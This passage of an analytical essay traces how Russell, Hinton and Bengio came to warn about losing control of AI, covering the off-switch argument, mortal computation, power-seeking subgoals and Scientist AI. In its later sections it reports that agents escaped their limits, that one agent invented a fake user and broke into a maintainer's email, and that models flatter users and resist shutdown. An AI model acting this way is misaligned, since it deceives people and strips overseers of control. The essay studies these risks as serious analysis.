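The remaining objection is that nobody builds leading AI systems this way. Developers train large language models to predict human text and then adjust them with rewards for good answers and finished tasks. Such a model has no explicit set of probabilities over what its user wants, so the theorems do not directly apply to it. In 2022 Russell thought it likely that within a decade the field would swing back towards systems built on logic and probability, which would have made his approach easier to adopt. He called the language understanding of the models of the time "brittle and often parrot-like", and thought it overly optimistic to expect general-purpose AI from more data and computing power alone. Events since then have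 gone against his forecast.

He has since applied his criticism to language models. In an interview with the Estonian broadcaster ERR, summarised in Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026), Russell said that developers train chatbots to please users, so the chatbots may tell people what they want to hear even when it is false. This is the same fault as in the standard model, where the objective resembles the real one but differs from it in an important way. In a newer argument, reported in Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct* (2026), he told a conference in New Delhi in November 2026 that the survival instinct AI systems pick up from humans would give them a reason to act pre-emptively against people if they faced a general threat.

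This claim differs from the one about coffee. In 2016 Russell and his colleagues wrote that resistance to being switched off was "not caused by a built-in instinct" and followed from having almost any goal. In 2026 he described something like an instinct, which models copy from human writing. Both could be true, and two separate causes would make the danger more likely. But the older argument can be checked by logic alone, while the newer one is an empirical claim about what models learn in training and needs experiments to support it.

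Assistance games have made some progress towards realistic problems, though none of this work is near the scale of a commercial language model. Earlier studies used small grid worlds with about ten possible human goals. *AssistanceZero* (2025) raised the number to roughly 10 to the power of 400, in an environment similar to the building game Minecraft. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives the first efficient methods for a human and an assistant to learn to cooperate over many rounds, with a guarantee that approaches about 63 per cent of the best possible result. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), computing the robot's best strategy in full is still too slow to do while the robot is operating. The paper offers an exact shortcut, but only for problems where a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty.

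### Russell's position in 2026

Russell helped to popularise the term "alignment", but he has become more pessimistic about it. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian report on an interview he gave in October, says he first used "value alignment" in 2014 and now regrets it. He thinks people take it to mean building a machine that knows exactly what they want and can then be left to work alone, which he considers unattainable. This is consistent with the theory in *Human Compatible*, where the machine never finishes learning, but it is also a warning to companies that treat alignment as a test to pass before release. OpenAI had just scrapped the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because tests found it deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time," Russell said in the original interview, The Information's *Aligning AI With Human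 Goals Might Be Impossible*.

He also now puts more weight on measures that would work even if developers ignored his advice. In *If We Succeed* he already admitted he was "less sanguine" about enforcement, because a malicious person could remove the safeguards from a well-designed system. In the November 2026 ERR interview, he expected openly downloadable models to be powerful enough within a year to help people make biological weapons, and he suggested building a security lock into chips at the factory. He called a universal shutdown mechanism for AI agents difficult but necessary. It would need a cryptographic code that a dangerous model could not decipher, disable, or escape by copying itself. In the off-switch game, the machine leaves the switch alone because deferring serves its own aim, but a cryptographic switch has to work on a machine whose aims are wrong. The proposal therefore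 looks like an admission that such machines will arrive before ones that defer. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026) set his latest warning about AI agents beside reports that agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had already overstepped their limits.

### How much came from Russell's own research

Most of the content of Russell's research programme originated outside effective altruism. In 1991, two decades before effective altruism had a name, Russell and Eric Wefald published *Do the Right Thing*, a book about how an agent with limited computing power should make decisions. Russell proposed inverse reinforcement learning in 1998 and developed it with Andrew Ng in 2000, the year MIRI was founded. His critique of the standard model is aimed at the definition of rationality in his own textbook, which he had worked with throughout his career. AI researchers had accepted in the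 1980s that machines must be uncertain about the state of the world, and Russell extended that uncertainty to the objective. Alan Fern and colleagues had published a similar model in 2014 with the ordinary aim of making software assistants more helpful, which suggests that the mathematics would have been developed even if nobody had worried about extinction.

The research does not explain, however, why Russell became alarmed only around 2013. He had the question by 1995 and the main technical tool by 2000. Ng worked on the same tool and reached the opposite view, comparing fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell's fear came from an argument about objectives that had been available since Wiener, not from a sense that AI was suddenly close. He told the Carnegie Council in 2020 that several major problems stood between current technology and human-level intelligence,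 and he repeated the point in 2022.

Other people's arguments probably influenced Russell. The 2010 edition of the textbook discussed Yudkowsky's ideas about designing a friendly AI, so Russell knew of them before he changed his mind. The off-switch paper takes the point about self-preservation from a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro, and describes its model as similar in spirit to one that Yudkowsky and three co-authors published in 2015. Russell closes *If We Succeed* with a phrase of Bostrom's. If exposure to these ideas counts as a tie to effective altruism, he was not independent of it, though the ideas were older than the movement and he reworked them using his own methods.

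Russell's case is therefore good evidence that at least one leading scientist would have come to fear losing control of AI without effective altruism, though perhaps some years later. It is weaker evidence that the research programme would have grown as it did. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thank Coefficient Giving, under its old name, for supporting the off-switch paper. That money came three years after Russell changed his mind, but it helped fund the mathematics.

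## Geoffrey Hinton: the argument from digital and biological computation

Hinton's argument depends on a comparison between digital and biological computation that he worked out at Google in the early 2020s, whereas Russell's argument about objectives dates back to Wiener. In *The godfather of AI* (Lazarus, 2023), an interview with the Spectator, Hinton said he had believed neural networks were feeble imitations of the brain "for 49 of the 50 years" he worked on them. A machine more intelligent than people therefore seemed a very long way off.

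In those years, Hinton worried about AI mostly because of what people would do with it. He loathed autonomous weapons, and he had left a job in the United States over government funding of AI. He had "always kind of ignored" the idea that AI might wipe out humanity.

### Meeting Bostrom in 2015

Hinton had come across the idea by 2015, when he gave the keynote at a Royal Society conference in London where Bostrom also spoke. The New Yorker's profile of Bostrom ends with a conversation between them afterwards. Hinton expected AI "no sooner than 2070" and said he was "in the camp that is hopeless". When Bostrom asked whether he meant that AI would not be a cause for good, Hinton replied that political systems would use it to terrorise people. Bostrom then asked why he was doing the research. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that the prospect of discovery was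 "too sweet".

The reporter also asked Hinton whether people could control an AI. Hinton compared this to asking whether a child can control its parents. He said a baby can control its mother because of "biological hardwiring", but that less intelligent things did not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. He has repeated both points ever since.

So in 2015 Hinton already accepted the step in the argument that many AI researchers find hardest to believe, but he had no reason to think the problem was close, and he kept working for another eight years. The encounter is good evidence that hearing the case did not alarm him, and the long delay afterward counts against the idea that Bostrom's circle talked him into his fear. He may still have taken his view of control from the debate over Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which had come out the year before, or he may have reached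 it himself.

### Computers whose knowledge dies with them

Much of Hinton's late research at Google was about energy use. A brain runs on about 30 watts, and a large neural network needs vastly more, partly because a digital chip uses enough power to make each transistor unmistakably on or off. This precision lets engineers run the same program on any chip of the right type and get the same result.

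In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*, a paper he posted in December 2022, Hinton considered what engineers could save by giving up that precision. Most of a neural network's computation consists of multiplying inputs by weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, and adding the results. In an analog circuit, the input can be a voltage and the weight can be how easily a component conducts. The current through the component is then the product of the two, and currents that meet on a wire add together, so the circuit does the arithmetic using very little energy.

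But cheap analog components vary, so a weight set to 0.50 might act like 0.47 on one chip and 0.55 on the next. A network can learn to exploit the quirks of its own chip, but its weights will then be useless on another. Hinton called this mortal computation, because what the network has learned is lost when its hardware dies. A new machine can still learn from an old one by imitating its outputs, much as a pupil learns from a teacher.

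Analog hardware also causes problems for backpropagation, the usual way of training a network. Backpropagation works backwards from the error in the output to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. That calculation needs an accurate description of what the network did, which nobody has for a chip whose exact behaviour is unknown. Hinton's alternative runs the network forwards twice, once on real data and once on fake data. Each layer adjusts its own weights to become more active for the real data and less active for the fake, without needing information about what the rest of the network is doing. On a standard test of handwritten digits, one version got about 1.4 per cent wrong, close to the result from backpropagation, but it took about three times as many passes through the training examples.

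Up to this point Hinton was trying to make computers more like brains, and the paper has no warning about human survival. Five months later he drew a very different lesson from the same comparison in "Two Paths to Intelligence", a public lecture at Cambridge on 25 May 2023 co-hosted by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). According to the abstract in CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), digital computers have two advantages over mortal ones. They can run many identical copies of one model and pool what the copies learn, and they can use backpropagation, which "scales much better than any procedure yet found for analog hardware". Hinton concluded that large digital systems were probably far better than biological ones at acquiring knowledge and might soon be much more intelligent than people. The magazine Noema took his claim to be that digital computation "will one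 day prevail", which is firmer than his own "probably" and "may".

The brain is what Hinton calls a mortal computer, because its connections suit one particular set of neurons and can't be copied into another brain. He had spent his career assuming that this was the kind of machine to imitate. He changed his mind partly because he failed to find a learning method for it that scaled as well as backpropagation. That failure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nobody knows what learning procedure the brain uses, and evolution may have found a good analog method that engineers had not yet invented in 2023.

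### How much identical copies can share

Suppose two copies of a model start with the same weights, and one trains on a chemistry document while the other trains on a legal one. One particular weight is 0.5000 in both. Training on the chemistry document would raise it by 0.0040, and training on the legal document would lower it by 0.0010. The average change is 0.0015, so both copies set the weight to 0.5015. They do the same for every other weight, so each copy learns something from both documents.

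With *n* copies, the rule for each weight is:

shared change = (change 1 + change 2 + … + change *n*) ÷ *n*

In the simplest form of training, copies that combine their changes after every step get exactly the same result as a single model that had read everything. A thousand copies can therefore read a thousand libraries in the time one copy takes to read one. If the copies go many steps without combining their changes, the average only approximates the single model's result.

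People have to use language instead. Take a model with a trillion weights, each stored as 16 bits. That is 16 trillion bits, which a link carrying 100 billion bits a second can transfer in under three minutes. Coupé and colleagues estimated in 2019, from recordings in 17 languages, that human speech conveys about 39 bits a second. At that rate the sum is:

16,000,000,000,000 ÷ 39 ≈ 410 billion seconds ≈ 13,000 years

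Hinton makes a similar comparison. According to notes on one of his lectures, *Hinton: language as a modelling medium and mortal computation*, a sentence carries about 100 bits, while one round of sharing between copies transfers trillions of bits. At 100 bits per sentence, our example would take 160 billion sentences.

Both calculations exaggerate the gap because they count raw bits rather than knowledge. Engineers can often store each of a model's weights in 4 bits instead of 16 with little loss of knowledge, which cuts the 13,000 years to about 3,250. Sentences also draw on what the listener already knows. "The bridge is closed" contains few bits but can change the routes of drivers across a city. Similarly, a chemist can tell another chemist about a new reaction without conveying everything else she knows.

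Models can share what they learn by averaging their weights only if they are copies of the same model, because two models trained separately use their weights for different things. This sharing also happens mainly during training. Hinton told Lazarus that when one agent learns something, "all the others know it instantly", but the copies of ChatGPT talking to customers in 2023 had fixed weights and learned nothing lasting from each other's conversations.

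Even with a large discount, the advantage is real. Hinton's example was a doctor who has seen 100 million patients, including dozens with a condition that an ordinary doctor might never meet. He also pointed to backpropagation. In *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Brown reports him saying that language models have far fewer connections than the brain's 100 trillion or so, yet know a thousand times as much as a person. One reply is that they have also read vastly more than any person could. A child learns to speak from a tiny fraction of the text that a language model needs, so the brain may still learn more from each example. This objection concerns how the machines got ahead. It does little to show that they won't stay ahead, because a company can always give its copies more to read.

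### The joke, and leaving Google

Hinton's other reason was a demonstration that Google's language model PaLM could explain why a joke was funny. "That shocked me," he told Lazarus, and he came to think that this might be a much better form of intelligence, in which case "it'll replace us". Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke* treats the joke and the sharing of information between networks as two separate realisations.

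In one of the jokes Google published, the company's chip team hires an eloquent whale, which teaches the team to communicate between two pods. PaLM explained that a pod is both a group of whales and a group of Google's chips. This required identifying the word with two meanings and explaining why the speaker had combined them. Hinton had apparently thought of that sort of understanding as a distant goal. But the engineers had made the test easier by first showing the model two other jokes with explanations. Explaining a pun is also far from planning a takeover, so PaLM's answer is better evidence of how much machines had improved than of any danger.

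Hinton probably changed his mind over some months and for several reasons, rather than in one sudden shock. PaLM's ability to explain jokes was probably the easiest reason to describe. Google published PaLM's explanations in April 2022, eight months before Hinton's paper recommended mortal computation to engineers who wanted to save energy. He may have needed time to think, or later systems may have helped convince him. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by May 2023 he was talking about GPT-4, which he said was starting to reason with common sense. He was also in regular touch with Ilya Sutskever, his former student and then OpenAI's chief scientist, whom he described as "quite concerned".

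Hinton gave Lazarus three reasons for leaving Google. He was 75 and found the technical work harder. He wanted to praise Google for having acted responsibly, and people would believe him more readily if he no longer worked there. He also said that "there's inevitable self-censorship if you work for an organisation", even one that does not tell its staff what to say. He could afford to leave because he had sold his company to Google in 2012 for $44 million.

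Hinton did not renounce his life's work. He said that pursuing it had been a wise decision at the time, because the benefits looked certain and the risks looked distant. In 2023 he also saw no chance of a pause, because he thought China would not stop if the West did.

### From better intelligence to loss of control

Hinton's argument needs further steps to get from fast learning to loss of control, and those steps have little to do with hardware. The ability to copy trillions of bits does not by itself make a system dangerous, since backup services can do it too.

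Hinton begins by predicting that people will let AI systems act in the world and set their own subgoals, because a system that can break a task into parts gets more done. In 2023 this was still a forecast, and Lazarus heard it as a thought experiment about a household robot far more intelligent than its owner. Companies have since built AI agents that work this way, so the objection that a language model only answers questions is now weak.

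Hinton then argues that control is useful to almost any system with subgoals. His example is a baby in a highchair who drops a spoon, watches his mother pick it up, and drops it again. The baby is learning to control his mother, and control makes his other goals easier to reach. Hinton says an AI will "very quickly" notice that control is useful in the same way.

The baby is not a very good example, because evolution gave him instincts and needs that a computer program does not have. But the point holds without him, and it is the same as Russell's about fetching the coffee. A system can seek power without enjoying it, as long as power helps with its task. How much it helps depends on the task. A program that translates one page and then stops gains almost nothing from controlling anyone, while an agent told to maximise a company's profits over ten years could gain a great deal. Hinton tends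 to speak as though every capable system would be like the profit-maximising agent.

Lazarus asked Hinton whether such systems would necessarily want more power. Hinton answered with an argument from evolution. If there are several AGIs, the one that makes the most copies of itself will win, and being nice to people may not help it do so. At present it probably does help, because people decide which models to run and mostly choose ones that seem useful and pleasant. Selection would start to favour the kind of AI that Hinton fears only once AI systems could arrange their own copying against human wishes, and by then people would already have lost a good deal of control. His reply therefore describes how a loss of control could get worse, and he needs the argument about subgoals to explain how it would begin.

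Hinton argues that a system without a body might get control by manipulating people. At the conference that Brown covered, he said that AI has read "everything Machiavelli ever wrote" and that a system that cannot pull levers can get people to pull them. He noted that someone who can manipulate people can "invade a building in Washington" without going there. Manipulation is also his best answer to the suggestion that we could just unplug a dangerous machine, although when Lazarus raised it, he only smiled and misquoted the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Digital immortality is also relevant to unplugging, because destroying a computer does not destroy a model if someone or something has saved its weights elsewhere. But the weights can do nothing without another very large computer to run on, and people own such computers.

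The last step is the claim from 2015 that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones. Hinton told Lazarus that the only exception he knew was a baby and its mother. He didn't count the Covid virus, because it harmed people without being in charge of them. One could add many other human cases, such as generals who command physicists, or voters who can dismiss a minister cleverer than any of them. Hinton would reply that the gap in intelligence is small in these cases, as he does about mothers and babies.

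That is a fair answer, but it leaves very little evidence for his rule. Most of the cases he has in mind must be people and other animals, and no animal designed the human brain or chose what it would learn. AI developers do both for their models, though imperfectly. His exception works because evolution shaped what mothers want. So the rule suggests that people could not overpower a superintelligence after building it, but it leaves open whether they could build one that would not want to overpower them.

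### Ten per cent, fifty per cent and the bus

When Lazarus pressed him in 2023 for the chance that AI would wipe out billions of people, Hinton said that if there are two alternatives and you understand very little, you should say 50 per cent. He called this "very sloppy", and it is, because the answer depends on how many outcomes we list. With three (extinction, lasting human control, and something in between), the same reasoning gives 33 per cent. By June 2025 his figure was 10 to 20 per cent (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*).

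Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September 2026 that this figure was "not grounded on science" and that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, not making a specific prediction (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, citing an interview with the Guardian). He said that you would not get on a bus if you heard it had a 10 per cent chance of crashing.

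Hinton and Huang were answering different questions. Hinton is right that a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify drastic precautions. But his bus example doesn't support the 10 per cent figure, because bus companies know how often buses crash and no such record exists for superintelligence. Huang is right that the figure has no scientific derivation, but neither does a figure close to zero. Hinton's 2016 statement that hospitals should stop training radiologists was badly premature, while he later thought his 2015 forecast had underestimated how fast AI would advance.

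### The mother and the baby

In August 2025 Hinton based a proposal on his earlier exception. He told a conference in Las Vegas that any intelligent AI agent would soon develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control. He said that trying to dominate such a system would fail, so developers should give it something like a maternal instinct. Rogelberg quotes him: "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me." He thought most of these AI mothers would not want to remove their maternal instinct, because they would not want people to die.

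Hinton had expressed this hope in an earlier film interview, the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*. He said that people might be able to keep AI systems caring more about humans than about themselves, then added, "But maybe not."

The part about self-modification is sensible, because a system that truly cared about people would have a reason to go on caring, just as a loving parent would refuse a pill that ended the love. But nobody knows how to create the first generation of caring systems. Developers can reward a model for answers that sound caring, but as Hinton said in November 2026, getting answers that humans like is not the same as making sure that a system pursues "goals we intended". His argument from evolution is also a problem for the proposal, because if most of the systems were maternal and a few were not, the few might copy themselves faster unless the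 others stopped them.

A baby cannot overrule or replace its mother, who decides when it sleeps, although Hinton describes the baby as controlling her. People in a world of AI mothers would already have lost control, and their survival would depend entirely on the mothers' good will. An AI mother might refuse, for people's own good, to let them switch it off, whereas Russell's machine would let them because it was unsure what they wanted.

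### What Hinton was saying in late 2026

By October 2026 Hinton was warning of a much shorter timetable. In 2023 he had told Lazarus that AI might become smarter than people in twenty years, or perhaps five. In an interview that month, summarised in *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) on the Chinese business site Huxiu, he thought there might be only one or two years left to prepare. He said that AI would not stop and that people should not refuse to use it, but that companies should have to prove a frontier model is safe before releasing it, as drug makers do. Constantin reports that Hinton and Bengio were also among about 400 scientists who signed an open letter in October 2026 calling for a global organisation to set rules for containing any AI capable of hacking, and to log each escape.

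Their letter came after OpenAI agents escaped their limits and attacked the AI-sharing site Hugging Face. In the interview Constantin cites, Hinton said people had once dismissed rogue agents that talk to each other as science fiction, "and it's all happened".

In November he shared a stage in Toronto with Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who helped develop the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers. *‘Sock puppets’* (Field, 2026) reports that Hinton admitted he and his peers had always assumed it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people. He now thought superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed. He said that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are very different things, and that asking people to supervise such a system would be like asking a five-year-old to supervise a very tough adult.

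Christiano gave the example of a test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent invented a second user to argue that the code was reasonable, and it broke into the maintainer's email. Hinton had described this behaviour in 2023, in which a system manipulates a person as a subgoal that nobody asked for. The episode supports his claim about subgoals better than any evidence he had then. But the agent was still pursuing a narrow task, so the episode does not show a general tendency to seek power.

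Christiano, not Hinton, gave the most alarming timeline: "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Their warnings are easy to confuse. *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer* (Sanganee, 2026), a Danish report, ran under a headline saying that a Nobel-winning professor warns AI will kill us in three years, but Hinton's own words in the article are milder. He had been saying that AI might overtake people within ten years, then heard at Christiano's lectures that it might take eighteen months, which frightened him.

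Stanciuc (2026), in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit*, lists Hinton among those briefing European leaders there on 13 November. Burne (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ warns humanity could be ‘toast’*, reports that he told the summit humanity could be "toast" if it cannot control AI. A week later he told Channel 4 News that there was "a significant chance" of AI exterminating people, almost the same words he had used in 2023. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, reports that he believed recursive self-improvement was close, and places him firmly among those who want to slow AI down.

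The remark about Christiano's lectures bears on Hinton's independence from effective altruism, because Christiano has long been close to the movement. Hinton's sense of how little time is left now comes partly from people like Christiano. Evidence from 2023 and earlier is therefore a better guide than Hinton's 2026 statements, which are poor evidence of what he would believe if the movement did not exist.

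### What he wrote down, and when

Hinton explained his change of mind within weeks of leaving Google, while his memory was fresh, and he has given the same technical reasons since. His December 2022 paper supports the technical half of his account, because it contrasts mortal and immortal computation and he wrote it before he had any public warning to justify. But no dated text from before the spring of 2023 shows him moving from that contrast to the conclusion that people were in danger, so the only evidence for that step is his own account.

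Hinton's own account is fairly believable, because it fits his work at the time and is too unusual to be a standard talking point. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had not based their case on analog circuits. The second half of his argument, about subgoals and control, is much less distinctive. Omohundro and Bostrom had published versions of it years earlier, and Hinton could have picked it up from many sources.

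Exposure is the only one of the four kinds of tie to effective altruism that clearly applies to Hinton before 2023. He had encountered the arguments at least eight years before he acted on them. PaLM and the work on analog hardware came from Google, and his income did not depend on the movement's donors. He would very probably have become worried at about the same time without the movement, since he was reacting to the progress of the machines. It is harder to say whether he would have described the danger in the same terms, because by 2023 anyone in AI who began to worry about extinction had a ready-made vocabulary for it.

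## Yoshua Bengio: from reasoning research to a warning

Hinton explained his change of mind mainly in interviews, but Bengio wrote an essay about his. He published *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* on his website in August 2023, while he was still getting used to the idea. He begins by denying that he ever said he felt "lost" over his life's work, as a BBC headline had reported. He had told the BBC that the situation was emotionally hard for people who had built a career and an identity on doing something good for society.

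Bengio started research in 1986 and spent most of his career looking for a few simple principles that might explain intelligence, much as a few laws explain much of physics. He gave little thought to misuse because AI systems could do so little. When companies took up deep learning in the 2010s, he became interested in its effects on society, which led to the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI in 2017 and 2018.

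### Reading Russell in 2019

Bengio read Russell's *Human Compatible* as a preprint. He understood its argument about misalignment and became more aware that humanity might not survive losing control of superhuman AI. But he did not take in what this meant for his own career, and he carried on with the same work, "somehow looking the other way". He still thought AI research was on a good path and needed only adjustments such as rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

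Bengio says his earlier reasons for not worrying were common among AI researchers. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and that society would enjoy large benefits long before it arrived. He also expected it to work so differently from current systems that nobody could design safety measures for it yet. These reasons all depended on human-level AI being distant, so he had little left to reassure him once he stopped believing that.

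Bengio has also described being uneasy earlier. In University Affairs' *'We haven't yet had an AI Hiroshima'* (2024), he recalled a time when hardly anyone thought AI could be used maliciously: "Only a few nuts like me were saying we needed to be careful." He also said he sensed trouble when Google and Meta adopted deep learning to improve their advertising. This account and his 2023 essay could both be true if his early worry was about companies influencing people, not about losing control of machines. Where they conflict, the essay is better evidence, because he wrote it closer to the events and it makes him look less far-sighted.

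### ChatGPT, GPT-4 and "system 2"

Psychologists sometimes divide thinking into system 1, which is fast and intuitive, and system 2, which is slow and deliberate. Recognising a friend's face uses system 1, while multiplying 17 by 24 in your head uses system 2. Bengio thought neural networks were good at intuition and poor at deliberate reasoning, and he had spent almost a decade trying to fix this. He argued in his papers that some necessary components were still missing.

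When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio immediately looked for its failures. Its incoherent answers suggested to him that it was still far from system 2 reasoning. Within a month or two, he was more impressed than reassured. The best systems had more or less mastered language, which he had not expected, and could usually at least appear to reason. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was clearly better at this. OpenAI had probably improved it with more computing power and longer training or better data, without any new principle.

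For more than two years, he had also been working on a new way to train large networks that might close the rest of the gap. If scale alone had closed part of it and his method might close the rest, human-level AI could be close. He had estimated that it would take "decades to centuries", but he now estimated 5 to 20 years with 90 per cent confidence, which means between 2028 and 2043.

These figures are rough judgements. In another 2023 post, *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio gave the same estimate of 5 to 20 years for superhuman AI, with 95 per cent confidence, and said he had previously estimated 20 to 100 years. Researchers also tend to be optimistic about their own methods. The FAQ includes a similar objection, that scientists who overcome one obstacle often find another behind it. Bengio agreed that this might happen again, but he thought it wiser to prepare because he had failed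 to foresee the recent progress and companies were spending billions of dollars on the remaining problems.

Developments so far have supported his view. His September 2026 post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes how companies now reward models for correct answers to checkable problems, and how the models learn to work through a private chain of thought before they respond. Whether or not this is system 2 in the psychologist's sense, it has closed much of the gap that worried him.

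### Which causes came first

Bengio's views shifted during the winter and spring of 2023, and he signed the pause letter in March. Some of the causes he gives in his essay came before he signed, and others came after.

| Cause | When | Place in the change |
|---|---|---|
| Research on system 2 | from about 2014 | before |
| Russell's *Human Compatible* | 2019 | before, with no effect on his work |
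| A grandchild | born about December 2021 | before |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | started it |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | during |
| Wider reading on AI safety | 2023 | apparently after he signed the letter |
| Hinton's Cambridge talk | May 2023 | after |

The behaviour of the models, interpreted through his own research, seems to have been the main reason he changed his mind. He had encountered the argument in Russell's book four years earlier, but it didn't seem urgent to him until ChatGPT. When he signed the letter, he was also thinking about misuse. Language models had learned a great deal about people and society, and anyone could redirect them to malicious ends with just a prompt or a little extra training. Programs such as AutoGPT had turned a chatbot into an agent that could act on the internet.

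The grandchild was 20 months old when Bengio wrote the essay, so Bengio had been a grandfather for about a year before ChatGPT without changing his mind about AI. Love for a child can make the subject harder to put aside, though it isn't evidence of how close human-level AI is. Bengio gave family a larger role when he looked back in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* (Goldman, 2026). He said he had shut out threatening thoughts about his research "until it kind of exploded in my face thinking about my children". The essay describes how his views changed gradually over months, which is probably closer to what happened.

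His reading on AI safety led him to the essay's starkest conclusion, that nobody yet knows how to make an AI agent controllable. Effective altruist donors had funded much of that research. Without their funding, he would very probably still have become alarmed in early 2023, because it was the models that alarmed him. But he might have taken longer to conclude that the control problem was unsolved, or relied on Russell for that conclusion.

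### "Without talking to each other"

In late August 2023, Bengio told TIME that he and Hinton had come to the same or very similar conclusions "without talking to each other". Yet his essay from the same month cites Hinton's talk at Cambridge.

The dates mostly support him. TIME first reported that Bengio had spoken out in May, the month Hinton announced his departure from Google, but later corrected this to March. Bengio therefore went public about two months before the Cambridge talk, so the talk did not prompt his decision. In his August essay, he draws on it for a separate point, that AI which matched people would automatically surpass them because of its digital advantages.

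Their agreement is still weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected scientists would be. Hinton was Bengio's mentor, they shared a Turing Award, and both were reacting to the same few language models. If people with their background tend to misjudge such models, both could be wrong in the same way. Their connection matters less to the question of who influenced them, because their common background was in deep learning rather than effective altruism.

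### The case in the 2023 questions and answers

Bengio wrote the FAQ as a dialogue with a sceptic, and says he would have liked the sceptic to win. He accepts Hinton's point that digital systems have advantages over brains, and the argument, made by Russell and others, that staying switched on and gaining control help with almost any goal. Reinforcement learning already produces systems with goals, and AutoGPT showed how easily people could add goals to a system that had none.

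Bengio illustrates Russell's point that a faulty goal does more damage in a more capable machine by comparing machines to companies. A larger company can find more loopholes in the law than a smaller one, and can lobby to change it. Many weaker people can combine against a strong one, and democracy depends on this. But he doubts that society's defences against human wrongdoers would hold against a stronger form of intelligence.

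Bengio also gives more weight than Russell to people who would cause a catastrophe on purpose. Someone had already built ChaosGPT, an agent instructed to destroy humanity, as a joke. With enough users, deliberate misuse becomes likely even if very few people would attempt it. If a million people have access to a dangerous system and each has a one-in-a-million chance of using it for mass harm, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 63 per cent. With a thousand users, it is about 0.1 per cent.

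Bengio says that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would cut the overall risk by almost as much, and in this example it cuts the risk by a factor of about 630. But limiting access works well only if dangerous users are very rare. If each user's chance were one in 10,000, limiting access to a thousand users would still leave a risk of nearly 10 per cent, down from near certainty.

The sceptic objects that nobody could have written airline safety rules before the Wright brothers flew. Bengio replies that ChatGPT already had more than 100 million users, so AI was well past that stage. He adds that people proposed controls on atomic power in the 1910s, long before anyone knew what form it would take.

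### A small chance of a very large loss

Bengio asked experts to estimate four probabilities:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company can afford.
- B: if so, someone will order it to do something catastrophic.
- C: if so, someone will make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: if B or C happens, existing defences will protect us anyway.

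He combines them like this:

risk = A × (1 − (1 − B) × (1 − C)) × (1 − D)

With illustrative values of 50, 40, 30 and 90 per cent, the risk is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.7) × 0.1, or 2.9 per cent. If defences work 50 per cent of the time instead of 90, the risk rises to 14.5 per cent. The formula makes it easier to see where two people disagree, but they still have to estimate the values themselves.

His next step is that even a small probability justifies action. The expected loss from an event is its probability multiplied by its size. A 1 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people gives:

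0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80 million expected deaths

A policy that reduced the chance from 1 to 0.9 per cent would save 8 million lives on average. Few other policies could save as many, so on this reasoning even expensive precautions are worthwhile.

This reasoning seems to justify too much. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone still gives 8,000 expected deaths, and if we also count future generations, hardly any risk is small enough to ignore. The same reasoning can also be used against precautions, since slowing AI might delay a drug that would have stopped a terrible pandemic. The sceptic in the FAQ warns that fear of extinction could give authoritarian governments an excuse to watch everyone. If both action and inaction carry a tiny chance of catastrophe, we cannot use this calculation to decide what to do without reliable probabilities.

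Bengio answers that "unlikely" and "uncertain" are different. If a scenario is broadly plausible and only its details are unclear, people should investigate it instead of dismissing it. This is a good reason to treat AI differently from an alien invasion, because we can describe how AI could cause the harm and many experts take it seriously. But it means he has to show that the probability isn't tiny, which the calculation seemed to make unnecessary. He says democracy and human rights are themselves needed to reduce the risk, since rulers without checks make reckless decisions. That may be true, but governments might still choose precautions incompatible with freedom.

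In later work he relies more on the precautionary principle, which does not need an exact probability. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) apply it to extremely severe harms of unknown likelihood, and cite research on dangerous pathogens and geoengineering as precedents. The August 2023 essay gives an example from 1939. The physicist Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10 per cent and thought the conservative response was to play it down. Leo Szilard thought it was to assume a chain reaction would happen and prepare for it. Bengio thinks scientists should avoid claims they cannot support, but decision-makers should act as Szilard did.

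### Scientist AI

Bengio's proposed solution also appears in the 2023 FAQ. He was "quite confident" that people could build a useful superhuman oracle, a system that answers questions and has no goals, if they were willing to forgo agency in the system. He immediately noted a weakness in this approach. Someone could write a program that repeatedly queries the oracle for the next action and carries it out.

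In February 2025 Bengio and colleagues developed the oracle idea into "Scientist AI". They treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on a system's intelligence, its goals, and its affordances, meaning the actions available to it. A fully paralysed person, for example, may be brilliant but has almost no affordances. Developers could therefore increase an AI's intelligence while restricting its goals and its ability to act.

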